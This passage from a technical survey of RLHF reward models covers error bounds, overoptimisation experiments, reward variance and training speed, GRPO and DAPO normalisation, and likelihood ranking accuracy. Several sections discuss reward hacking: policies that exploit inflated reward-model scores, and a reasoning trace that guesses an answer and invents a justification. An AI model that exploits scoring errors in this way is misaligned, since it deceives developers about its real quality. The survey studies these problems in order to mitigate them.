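The error rate grows more slowly when the policy favours only one response in each misranked pair. If a policy gives the worst of the 1,000 responses half the time and spreads the other half evenly over the rest, $C$ is 500. The error rate rises from 0.2% to 50%, a factor of 250 rather than 250,000.

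Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that several earlier bounds on the true reward lost in RLHF also grow with the square of a coverage coefficient. They object that such coefficients are hard to compute, partly because they depend on the unknown true reward.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses an average form of coverage, which is less sensitive to a few extreme responses. For a single prompt and a reward model trained on the reference model's responses, its bound is

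$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_\phi] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*]\Big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)^{2}\Big]}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(r_\phi - r^*)^2\big]}$$

Suppose the reward model scores one of 1,000 equally likely responses 1 point too high and the rest correctly. The root-mean-square error is only 0.03. If the new policy gives that response half the time, the coverage factor is 15.8 and the bound is 0.50, which equals the actual difference between the average proxy reward and the average true reward.

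The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the one it would have learned from the true reward. According to a lemma in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025), if every score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward, apart from a constant for each prompt, the coverage coefficient between the two policies is at most $e^{2\varepsilon/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With errors of up to 0.1, this bound rises from 1.2 at $\beta = 1$ to 55 at $\beta = 0.05$, so the same error can matter much more when the penalty is weaker.

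### Overoptimisation in experiments

Overoptimisation is when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Gao and colleagues measured it systematically in 2022. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on preference labels from this model, then optimised policies against the smaller models.

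The true reward first rose and then fell, both with best-of-N and with PPO. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they fitted the curves

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a' - b'\log d)$$

where the coefficients depend on the reward model and its training data. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = a/2b$. Gao and colleagues chose its form using batches of up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the true reward peaked later and higher.

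Noise in the scores cannot fully explain the fall. If the proxy reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a higher proxy reward would always raise the expected true reward, though by less than the proxy reward. This is why the selector with 75% accuracy in the normal model kept the same share of the gain for every $N$. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better because that was true in its training data, then give high scores to answers far longer than any in that data.

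In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier, because the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Later experiments found the same pattern with other methods:

- *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the PPO curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. They overoptimise too, although they have no separate reward model.
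- In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), test scores on tasks that relied on a Bradley-Terry reward model improved until step 2,100 and then declined. On tasks where a verifier checked the answers, they kept improving throughout.
- The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that reason in writing before they give a score. They beat models that answer directly on validation tests, but the advantage shrank and often reversed when a policy trained against them.

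Fluri and colleagues warn in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) that a reward model with a small training error can still lead to high regret, which is the true reward lost compared with the best policy. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama attribute overoptimisation to the change in the distribution of responses as the policy is trained. They point out that unlimited training data would not solve this. Unless the reward model can represent the true reward exactly, it can only approximate it, and the best approximation for the initial policy's responses is usually not the best one for a later policy's.

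Their remedy retrains the reward model on the old labelled pairs during training. Each pair counts in proportion to how much likelier the current policy is to produce it:

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

This is a product of two ratios, for the same reason that the error bound contains $C^2$. The method requires no new labels. After two retrainings, a separate large reward model that stood in for the true reward preferred the policy's summaries to the reference summaries more often:

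| Policy (summarisation) | Standard training | With retrained reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |

The improvement for chatbots was only about 3 points.

It is unclear how much of this comes from the weights. The method also measures the KL penalty from the most recent policy instead of the original one. In a separate test on Pythia 1B, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%. In their language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues raise the weights to the power 0.001 to keep a few pairs from dominating. This turns a weight of a million into 1.014, so most pairs probably count about as much as they would without weights.

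Reward models do not always become less accurate as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B against a language-model judge whose score is its estimated probability that an answer is correct. Across the 25,600 answers the policy produced in one run, the judge's estimates differed from the actual success rates by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between them did not widen. This counterexample is limited to a small policy and questions with a definite answer.

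A developer can look for drift by measuring accuracy on the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues report accuracy separately for responses from the initial policy and from other sources. Overoptimisation sets in later, so the developer has to repeat the measurement during training to detect it.

### Smaller gaps between better responses

Accuracy may also fall during training because the policy has improved. Suppose the reference model's true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a reward model's score differences have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average reward gap between two responses is 0.33, and the reward model ranks 86% of pairs correctly. The optimal policy for the true reward with $\beta = 0.05$ gives nearly all good responses, with an average gap of only 0.05. With errors of the same size, accuracy drops to 59%.

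When the gaps in quality between answers shrink, each ranking mistake does less harm, so the fall in accuracy is less serious than it looks. But if a policy mixes good answers with answers that exploit an error in the reward model, the gaps between them can be larger than any in the original data.

Mistakes among good responses still matter more than mistakes among bad ones, since a well-trained policy rarely gives bad ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, derive a formula for this. They assume that the reference model's true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the reward model has the same spread of scores but may assign them to the wrong responses. If $g(u)$ is the true reward of a response with score $u$, the optimal policy's average true reward is

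$$\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

The factor $e^{u/\beta}$ gives by far the most weight to the highest scores. Suppose one reward model reverses the order of the best 40% of responses, and another reverses the worst 40%. Both have an accuracy of 84%, and with $\beta = 0.05$ both policies have the same KL divergence from the reference model. The average true reward is 0.65 with the first reward model and 0.95 with the second, as high as it would be with a perfect reward model.

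Zhang and colleagues then tested rubrics, which are checklists that a language model uses to score a response. With rubrics written from the prompt alone, the scores agreed with GPT-4.1's preferences on 66.2% of pairs of responses from the base model being trained, but on only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger model. Rubrics often give two very good answers the same score, and the researchers counted ties as wrong, so a figure below 50% does not mean that the rubrics were worse than guessing.

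Refining the rubrics by comparing four pairs of excellent responses raised accuracy to 49.2% on the stronger model's pairs and 68.9% on the base model's pairs. The trained policy's win rate on health questions rose from 21.7% to 31.4%. In extended training, policies trained with the original rubrics peaked early and then got worse, while those trained with extensively refined rubrics kept their gains much longer. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so these experiments test how well rubrics capture one model's preferences rather than people's.

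Retraining a reward model on the improved policy's responses can backfire if the remaining gaps are zero. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) gives the example of two equally correct answers, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", which a reward model scored 7.719 and 7.469. One retraining method treats the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group as preferred and rejected. This would train the reward model to widen the score gap between the two answers, which it could only do by learning to favour a particular wording.

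### Jumps between equally good responses

When several responses are equally good, a tiny change in the reward can switch the policy from always giving one to always giving another. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves this for policies that maximise reward without a penalty. If "red" and "green" both score 1, a policy that always gives "red" is optimal. If the score of "green" then rises by a millionth, the only optimal policy is to always give "green".

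A policy that chooses evenly among the highest-scoring responses still jumps when a tie breaks. If seven colours tie for the highest score, it gives each one a seventh of the time. After a tiny increase in one colour's score, it always gives that colour, so six-sevenths of its probability has moved.

The highest achievable reward, however, changes very little. If no score changes by more than $\varepsilon$, neither does the best score for a prompt. Xu proves a similar result for text generated one token at a time.

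Switching between responses with the same true reward does no harm. More generally, if every proxy reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward, the top-scoring response is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one, even if the policy's answers change drastically from one version of the reward model to the next.

The switch can greatly reduce true reward when responses tie in proxy reward but not in true reward. Xu's main example is a reward that checks only the final answer. Suppose one response reaches the right answer by sound reasoning and has a true reward of 1. Another guesses the answer, invents a justification and has a true reward of 0.4. Both get a proxy reward of 1. If an error of a millionth in the score favours the second response, a policy that simply maximises the score loses 0.6 in true reward. A test set that labels responses only as correct or incorrect would count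 this pair as a tie, so it could not reveal the problem.

The KL penalty turns the jump into a gradual change. If the reference model gives both responses equally often and their scores differ by $\delta$, the optimal policy gives the higher-scoring one with probability $\sigma(\delta/\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.05$, a difference of a millionth leaves the probability at almost exactly 50%, while a difference of 0.2 raises it to 98%. If the scores are exactly equal, the policy keeps the reference model's proportions. It avoids the loss from switching to the invented justification, but it doesn't learn to prefer the sound reasoning.

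Xu suggests breaking such ties, for example with a small penalty on length so that the model reasons more concisely. This helps only if the shorter response is at least as good. Suppose the sound reasoning is 100 words longer than the invented justification, and the penalty is 0.001 per word. With $\beta = 0.05$, the policy gives the invented justification 88% of the time, and its average true reward falls from 0.70 to 0.47.

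## How small reward differences slow training

Dividing all the scores and $\beta$ by ten leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but plain gradient ascent then takes ten times as long to reach it, because every term in the objective is ten times smaller. Developers usually run RLHF for only a few passes over the prompts, so a policy that learns slowly may never get near its optimum.

### Reward variance

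Razin and colleagues measure how far apart the scores are by the reward variance, which is the variance of the proxy reward over responses drawn from the policy for one prompt. It equals half the mean squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled responses:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r_\phi(x,y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r_\phi(x,y) - r_\phi(x,y'))^2\big]$$

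If a policy gives two responses equally often and they score 0.9 and 0.5, the reward variance is 0.04. If they score 0.501 and 0.500, the variance is only 0.00000025, although the ranking is the same. The variance is therefore small when the proxy reward model gives common responses equal or nearly equal scores. Rare responses add little to it. A response that scores 1 when all others score 0 adds only about 0.001 if the policy gives it 0.1% of the time.

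The link to training speed is easiest to see in a tabular policy, which has one adjustable number, a logit, for each response. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Without a KL penalty, policy-gradient training changes the logit $\theta_y$ of each response at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r_\phi(y) - V_\phi\big)$$

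where $V_\phi$ is the policy's average proxy reward and $t$ is the number of training steps times the learning rate. If $V^*$ is the average true reward, it follows that

$$\frac{dV^*}{dt} = \sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big(r_\phi(y)-V_\phi\big)\big(r^*(y)-V^*\big) \;\le\; \mathrm{sd}(r_\phi)\,\mathrm{sd}(r^*)$$

where sd is the standard deviation over the policy's responses. When the scores hardly differ, the true reward hardly moves, however good the ranking is.

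We can solve the equation exactly for two responses that start out equally likely. Raising the probability of the better one to 90% takes 6.6 units of time if its score is higher by 1, 66 units if it is higher by 0.1, and about 6,600 if it is higher by 0.001. Best-of-N would pick the better response every time in all three cases.

### A lower bound on training time

The inequality above holds only at one moment, and the variance could grow as training proceeds. Razin and colleagues prove a bound that covers the whole run and applies to ordinary language models, which produce text one token at a time. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time until the average reward on some prompt has risen by $\gamma$. Then

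$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{c}{L^2 J^2}\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}[r_\phi(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

Here $L$ is the maximum length of a response, $J$ measures how strongly the model's outputs react to changes in its parameters, and $c$ depends on $\gamma$ and the strength of the KL penalty. An eightfold drop in variance doubles the bound. For tabular policies the exponent is −1/2, so a fourfold drop doubles it. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy reward.

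The proof builds on an earlier result that low reward variance makes the gradient of the objective small. A small gradient could still grow quickly once training starts, but Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient stays small for a long time. The parameters then barely move, the probabilities of the responses barely change, and the average reward can't rise much under any reward function.

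The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few samples. The bound is also too loose to predict how many steps a real run needs, because it divides by $8L^2$, which is about two million for responses of up to 512 tokens. Nor does the theorem show that a high variance guarantees fast training.

### Slow training with a perfect ranking

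A second theorem compares two reward models for the same tabular policy. One orders every pair correctly but keeps all its scores within an interval of width $1/T$. Its variance is at most $1/T^2$, so the time needed for a given gain grows in proportion to $T$, which can be arbitrarily large. The other gives a good response a score of 1 and all other responses low scores in reverse order of quality. If there are 1,000 responses of different quality and the good one is the best, this reward model orders only 999 of 499,500 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 0.2%. Yet the policy learns to give the good response in a time roughly proportional to $1/p$, where $p$ is that response's initial probability.

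The fast case requires a weak enough KL penalty and a policy that already produces a good response occasionally. Razin and colleagues conclude only that one cannot use accuracy to identify the better reward model when training time is limited, not that accuracy is harmful.

A developer could also counter this construction by multiplying the scores by $T$. But when Razin and colleagues scaled up the rewards in preliminary experiments, they saw the same trends. They point out that when the gradient is tiny, noise may dominate its estimates, and scaling amplifies the noise along with the signal. They suggest training reward models to leave a larger margin between responses instead, but have not tested this.

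The variance depends on the policy too. Suppose A and B are both excellent responses. One reward model gives A a score of 1 and everything else −1, and another does the same for B. If a policy produces A 10% of the time and B once in a million, the variance is 0.36 with the reward model that favours A and 0.000004 with the one that favours B. If the probabilities are swapped, the reward model that favours B works far better. A third theorem makes this precise for starting policies with the same average true reward. A leaderboard that ranks reward models without regard to the policy therefore cannot be right for every policy. Razin and colleagues found that the best of four public reward models varied with the language model.

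### The experiment with Pythia

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with RLOO on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences over a separate set of about 33,000 prompts. These models differed in the share of prompts whose response pairs came from the initial policy, from 100% to 0%. To make a reward model with perfect accuracy but low variance, they multiplied ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the policy's training prompts. For comparison, they also trained the policy directly on ArmoRM.

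They rescaled each model's scores to have the same overall spread across prompts and responses. The variance in the table counts only the spread among responses to the same prompt:

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
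| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect but flattened | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the flattened model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, even training on the true reward was slower than training on one of the proxies. ArmoRM's low variance helps explain this, since about three-quarters of the spread in its scores was between prompts, and the policy learns nothing from differences between prompts.

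The proxies' advantage did not last. Over six epochs, the true reward levelled off sooner with a proxy than with ArmoRM, and it could fall as the policy exploited errors in the scores. Reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy did poorly and tended to cause such exploitation. At the same true reward, accurate reward models had also moved the policy less far from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence.

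Razin and colleagues then correlated each property of the reward models with the rise in reward after one epoch, and repeated the experiment with a smaller policy in several variants. The table gives Pearson correlations. The last column averages the variance with on-policy and off-policy accuracy.

| Setting | Variance and proxy reward | Variance and true reward | On-policy accuracy and true reward | Combined measure and true reward |
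|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, another model as true reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, scores rescaled differently | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Variance predicts the rise in proxy reward well, but the rise in true reward much less reliably. In the last setting, it was a worse predictor than on-policy accuracy.

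These correlations rest on very few reward models. The reported rank correlations are consistent with six, the five trained models and the flattened one. With six points, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, but the correlation between variance and true reward was 0.71 for Pythia-2.8B. The five trained models also rank in exactly the same order by variance as by on-policy accuracy, so only the deliberately flattened model separates the two explanations. It shows that training can be slow despite a perfect ranking, but not how often real reward models have this problem. Its slow progress is also unsurprising, since half the prompts had almost no signal.

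### When a whole group gets the same score

GRPO would have undone the flattening, because dividing by the group's standard deviation almost completely cancels any rescaling of a prompt's scores. Razin and colleagues ran this experiment only with RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation.

Dividing by the standard deviation affects exact proxy ties and near-ties very differently. Scores of 0.500, 0.501, 0.499 and 0.500 have a standard deviation of 0.0007, so their advantages are 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0. Scores of 0.5, 1, 0 and 0.5 yield the same advantages. With RLOO, the highest-scoring response would have an advantage of 0.0013 in the first group and 0.67 in the second. If all four responses score 0.500, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the policy.

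*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares three popular algorithms by how they treat this standard deviation. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, and DAPO keeps it but replaces groups in which every response gets the same reward. The table gives the largest advantage in each group:

| Scores | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500, 0.500, 0.500, 0.500 | 0 | 0 | Group replaced |
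| 0.500, 0.501, 0.499, 0.500 | 1.41 | 0.001 | 1.41 |
| 0.5, 1, 0, 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.5 | 1.41 |

Exact proxy ties are common when a program marks answers as right or wrong. If a policy solves a problem 90% of the time, 19% of groups of 16 responses are entirely correct, and at 99% the figure is 85%, so a growing share of each batch is wasted as the policy improves. *DAPO* (2025) addresses this with dynamic sampling, which discards prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, adding dynamic sampling to four other changes raised the score of a model based on Qwen2.5-32B from 42 to 50. *DAPO* tested the changes in only one order, and the gain from dynamic sampling might have been smaller in another.

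Dynamic sampling can require many extra responses. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), a policy with success rate $p$ needs an average of $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$ samples to produce at least one right and one wrong answer, which is 3 samples at 50% and 100 at 99%. In *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains a model to judge image quality, 15.75% of GRPO groups had no variance. DAPO's dynamic sampling removed them all and slightly improved the results. But it needed 1.87 times as many responses and lengthened each epoch by about 40%, and the researchers went back to GRPO.

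*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that on hard prompts, dynamic sampling amplifies the advantages of wrong answers more than those of right ones. A rare right answer is nearly always in a mixed group already, so discarding groups with uniform rewards hardly changes the average advantage of right answers. Wrong answers mostly come from groups that are entirely wrong, where their advantage is zero, so discarding those groups makes their average advantage more negative. The policy then learns mainly to avoid the wrong answers it has sampled. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling hindered further improvement once accuracy had peaked at around step 75.

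### When a group's scores nearly tie

A reward model with continuous scores rarely produces exact ties, so DAPO's filter would keep nearly all groups, including those whose scores barely differ, such as 0.500 and 0.501. Whether GRPO should magnify such small differences depends on whether they reflect real differences in response quality.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies a model that can either bluff for a fixed reward or attempt a refutation, which earns a reward only if it is valid. Suppose a valid refutation earns 1.01 and a bluff earns 1. If every attempted refutation in a group is valid, the rewards for refuting and bluffing differ by only 0.01, but dividing by the group's standard deviation still pushes the policy strongly towards attempting refutations.

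*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats a learned reward model's score as the true reward plus random noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation with the scores is 0.995. If their standard deviation is only 0.05, the correlation falls to 0.45. GRPO gives both groups the same weight because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. Without that division, the noisier group would have about a ninth of the other's weight. In the paper's experiments, removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of responses with a Bradley-Terry reward model, but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that under GRPO's division, the minimum error in the estimated gradient is inversely proportional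 to the reward variance.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Pref-GRPO* that training against one reward model made images oversaturated, and training against another made them unnaturally dark, while the scores kept rising. They blame an "illusory advantage", which arises when similar images get almost the same score and dividing by the standard deviation inflates the differences. They argue that the gradient grows as one over the standard deviation, but this is true only if the differences between scores stay the same size. When all the differences shrink together, the advantages keep their size, so near-ties get as much weight as clear differences but not more.

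Their remedy compares the images in a group two at a time and uses each image's share of wins as its reward. This reduced the exploitation and raised the overall score on their own benchmark by 5.84 points. They credit the improvement partly to the larger variance of win rates. But GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which removes the difference in variance. Four almost identical images can also have win rates of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 if the comparisons are consistent, so a large variance doesn't mean that the images differ much in quality. The improvement more plausibly came from direct comparison being more reliable than separate scoring on close pairs, as Landesberg found when GPT-5 judged chatbot responses.

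Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also magnify a secondary reward that was meant to be small. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows that when the main reward ties within a group, a small additional term can determine the whole advantage, whatever its weight. With the length penalty that Xu suggests for breaking ties, for example, four correct answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words get advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 whether the penalty is 0.001 or 0.0001 per word. Reducing the weight helps only when the main reward varies, or when the spread becomes so small that the constant most implementations add to the divisor is significant.

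*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) suggests filtering out prompts with low reward variance or changing the divisor. For coding agents, *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a soft dead zone that sets scores close to the group average to zero, but it applies the dead zone after dividing by the standard deviation. In a group that scores 0.500, 0.501, 0.499 and 0.500, the division moves 0.501 and 0.499 far from the average, so a dead zone of moderate width would not remove them. A threshold on the raw scores would remove them, but the right threshold would depend on the scale of the scores.

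*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out that with only two responses per group, GRPO uses the order of their rewards but not the size of the difference. The higher-scoring response always has an advantage of 1 and the other −1.

### Reward errors that do no harm, or help

Even when reward variance is high at the start of training, learning can still be slow because the policy can get stuck along the way. Shang and colleagues study which responses gain probability during training and sort reward errors by their effect on the true reward. Their theory covers a single prompt, exact gradients and softmax policies in which each response has a list of features. If the features of different responses are unrelated, the logits follow the tabular equation given earlier.

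A response that scores below the policy's average proxy reward generally loses probability, and how far below it scores matters little. Ranking two such bad responses in the wrong order therefore lowers the reward model's ranking accuracy but hardly affects training. An error on the best response is an exception, because the policy needs to learn to produce that response.

Reward errors on responses that the policy almost never gives are also harmless for a while, because each response affects training updates in proportion to its probability. But the proof requires that probability to be exponentially small in the training time, so the result is compatible with overoptimisation, in which the policy eventually finds a rare response with an inflated score during a long run.

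A reward-model error can even help if it lowers the score of a mediocre response. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a true reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and 49 bad ones have a true reward of −1 and a probability of 1% each. The average true reward is −0.08. Training on the true reward raises the logit of the mediocre response at a rate of $0.5 \times 0.88 = 0.44$ and that of the best response at only $0.01 \times 1.08 = 0.011$, so the probability of the best response falls at first, even though its reward is the highest. Once the policy gives the mediocre response nearly every time, almost all sampled responses have the same reward, the gradient vanishes and training stalls.

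If a reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, only the best response is above average, and the policy moves straight towards it. The initial reward variance is 0.04 with this error and 0.81 without it, so training is faster with the reward that has the lower initial variance. Training on the true reward stalls because the variance collapses later. A developer who measures variance only for the initial policy would miss this collapse.

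Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough. If the best response has initial probability $p$, training takes time of at least order $p^{-14/13}$ on the true reward and at most order $p^{-1}$ on the erroneous reward. The ratio between these bounds grows very slowly as $p$ shrinks. Ignoring constants, it is only about 3 when $p$ is one in a million. In their simulations with the same rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre response and stagnated, and the stagnation lasted longer when the best response was rarer.

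The similarity between the mediocre response and the best one also matters. If learning the mediocre response makes the best one less likely, the delay is longer and the policy may never learn it. If the two are similar, like a nearly correct proof and a correct one, learning the mediocre response can help the policy reach the best one, and giving it a low score could prevent that.

The same mechanism makes some reward-model errors harmful even when the best response still has the highest score. A common bad response that gets a middling score can slow the policy's improvement just as a mediocre one does. Ranking accuracy gives this error the same weight as a harmless one, so Shang and colleagues also propose a revised accuracy measure.

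They tested the idea on partial credit, using GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints, such as starting with a verb, in every response. One reward gave 0.5 for each satisfied constraint, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. If every response in a group satisfies just the easy constraint, all of them score 0.5 and GRPO gives the model no training signal. When the two constraints were about equally easy at the start, both rewards tended to work well. There were exceptions, including cases where partial credit taught both constraints quickly and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so a developer can't choose between the two rewards from the initial success rates alone.

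## How well the trained model itself ranks responses

Even after RLHF, a policy often fails to assign a higher probability to a preferred response than to a rejected one. When Chen and colleagues tested open models trained with RLHF or DPO, most ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets.

Likelihood ranking accuracy differs from both the accuracy of a reward model and the accuracy of DPO's proxy reward $s_\pi$, which compares the policy with the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response 1% of the time and the rejected one 4% of the time, and DPO raises these to 3% and 5%. The first probability has tripled and the second has grown by a quarter, so $s_\pi$ ranks the pair correctly, even though the policy is still more likely to give the rejected response.

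### What a perfectly trained policy would rank correctly

Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy's probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta)$. If the reward model fits Bradley-Terry preferences exactly, the difference between the scores of two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ is $\operatorname{logit}(a) = \log\frac{a}{1-a}$, where $a$ is the share of raters who prefer $y_1$. Dividing the two probabilities and taking logarithms gives

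$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)} + \frac{\operatorname{logit}(a)}{\beta}$$

Chen and colleagues prove that the formula holds for the optimum of DPO as well as RLHF. The unit of these natural logarithms is the nat, and one nat is a factor of about 2.7. Suppose most raters prefer $y_1$ but the reference model makes $y_2$ 148 times likelier, an error of 5 nats. With $\beta = 0.1$, the outcome depends on the size of the majority:

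| Raters who prefer $y_1$ | Shift towards $y_1$ | Final log-ratio | Likelier response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −5 | $y_2$ |
| 55% | 2 | −3 | $y_2$ |
| 75% | 11 | 6 | $y_1$ |
| 99.9% | 69 | 64 | $y_1$ |

In general, the optimal policy corrects a reference error of $c$ nats only if $a$ exceeds $\sigma(\beta c)$, which is 62% here. When two responses are exactly tied, the policy keeps the reference model's preference. A near-tie shifts that preference only slightly, so even a perfectly trained policy can rank many near-ties wrongly.

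Some reference errors are too large for any realistic majority to correct. In one pair from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of chatbot comparisons, the labeller preferred a reply of about 150 words on choosing a VPN service to the reply "You're welcome." Pythia-2.8B gave the short reply a log-probability 458 nats higher. Even a 99.9% majority would correct this only if $\beta$ were about 0.015 or lower.

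In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) prove a similar condition for training on ranked lists of responses. For every two neighbouring responses that the reference model puts in the wrong order, $\beta$ must be at most the gap in their learned scores divided by the reference error. A single near-tie can therefore force $\beta$ close to zero.

### Measured and idealised accuracy

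The idealised ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that the optimal policy would rank correctly according to the formula. Chen and colleagues calculated it for $\beta$ values of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 10 on the AlpacaFarm validation set, which has votes from several raters on each pair. The table gives the lowest, median and highest of the five results. The per-token figures use the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities instead of the response's probability, which reduces the disadvantage of long responses.

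| Model | Measured | Idealised | Measured per token | Idealised per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 90 / 99 / 100% | 54% | 86 / 98 / 100% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 91 / 99 / 100% | 53% | 87 / 97 / 100% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 67 / 93 / 100% | 54% | 73 / 73 / 97% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 91 / 99 / 100% | 53% | 87 / 97 / 100% |

The measured accuracies are 19 to 59 points below the median idealised ones. Chen and colleagues call this difference the alignment gap.

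The idealised figures are probably too high, because a few votes give only a rough estimate of the true share $a$. Chen and colleagues treat a unanimous vote of four raters as a share of 99.9%. If the true share is 55%, four raters will be unanimous 13% of the time, and the calculation then uses a shift of 69 nats at $\beta = 0.1$ instead of the correct 2.

The lowest figures are also hard to reconcile with the formula. Raising $\beta$ can only lower the idealised accuracy, so they should come from $\beta = 10$. At that setting, even a unanimous vote shifts the log-ratio by only 0.7 nats, which corrects a wrong ranking only if the reference model made the rejected response less than twice as likely as the chosen one. Zephyr-7B-SFT, the version of Zephyr before DPO, ranks 41.5% of the pairs correctly. An idealised accuracy of 90% would require it to misrank nearly half of all pairs by less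 than a factor of two, but the probabilities of whole responses usually differ by far more than that.

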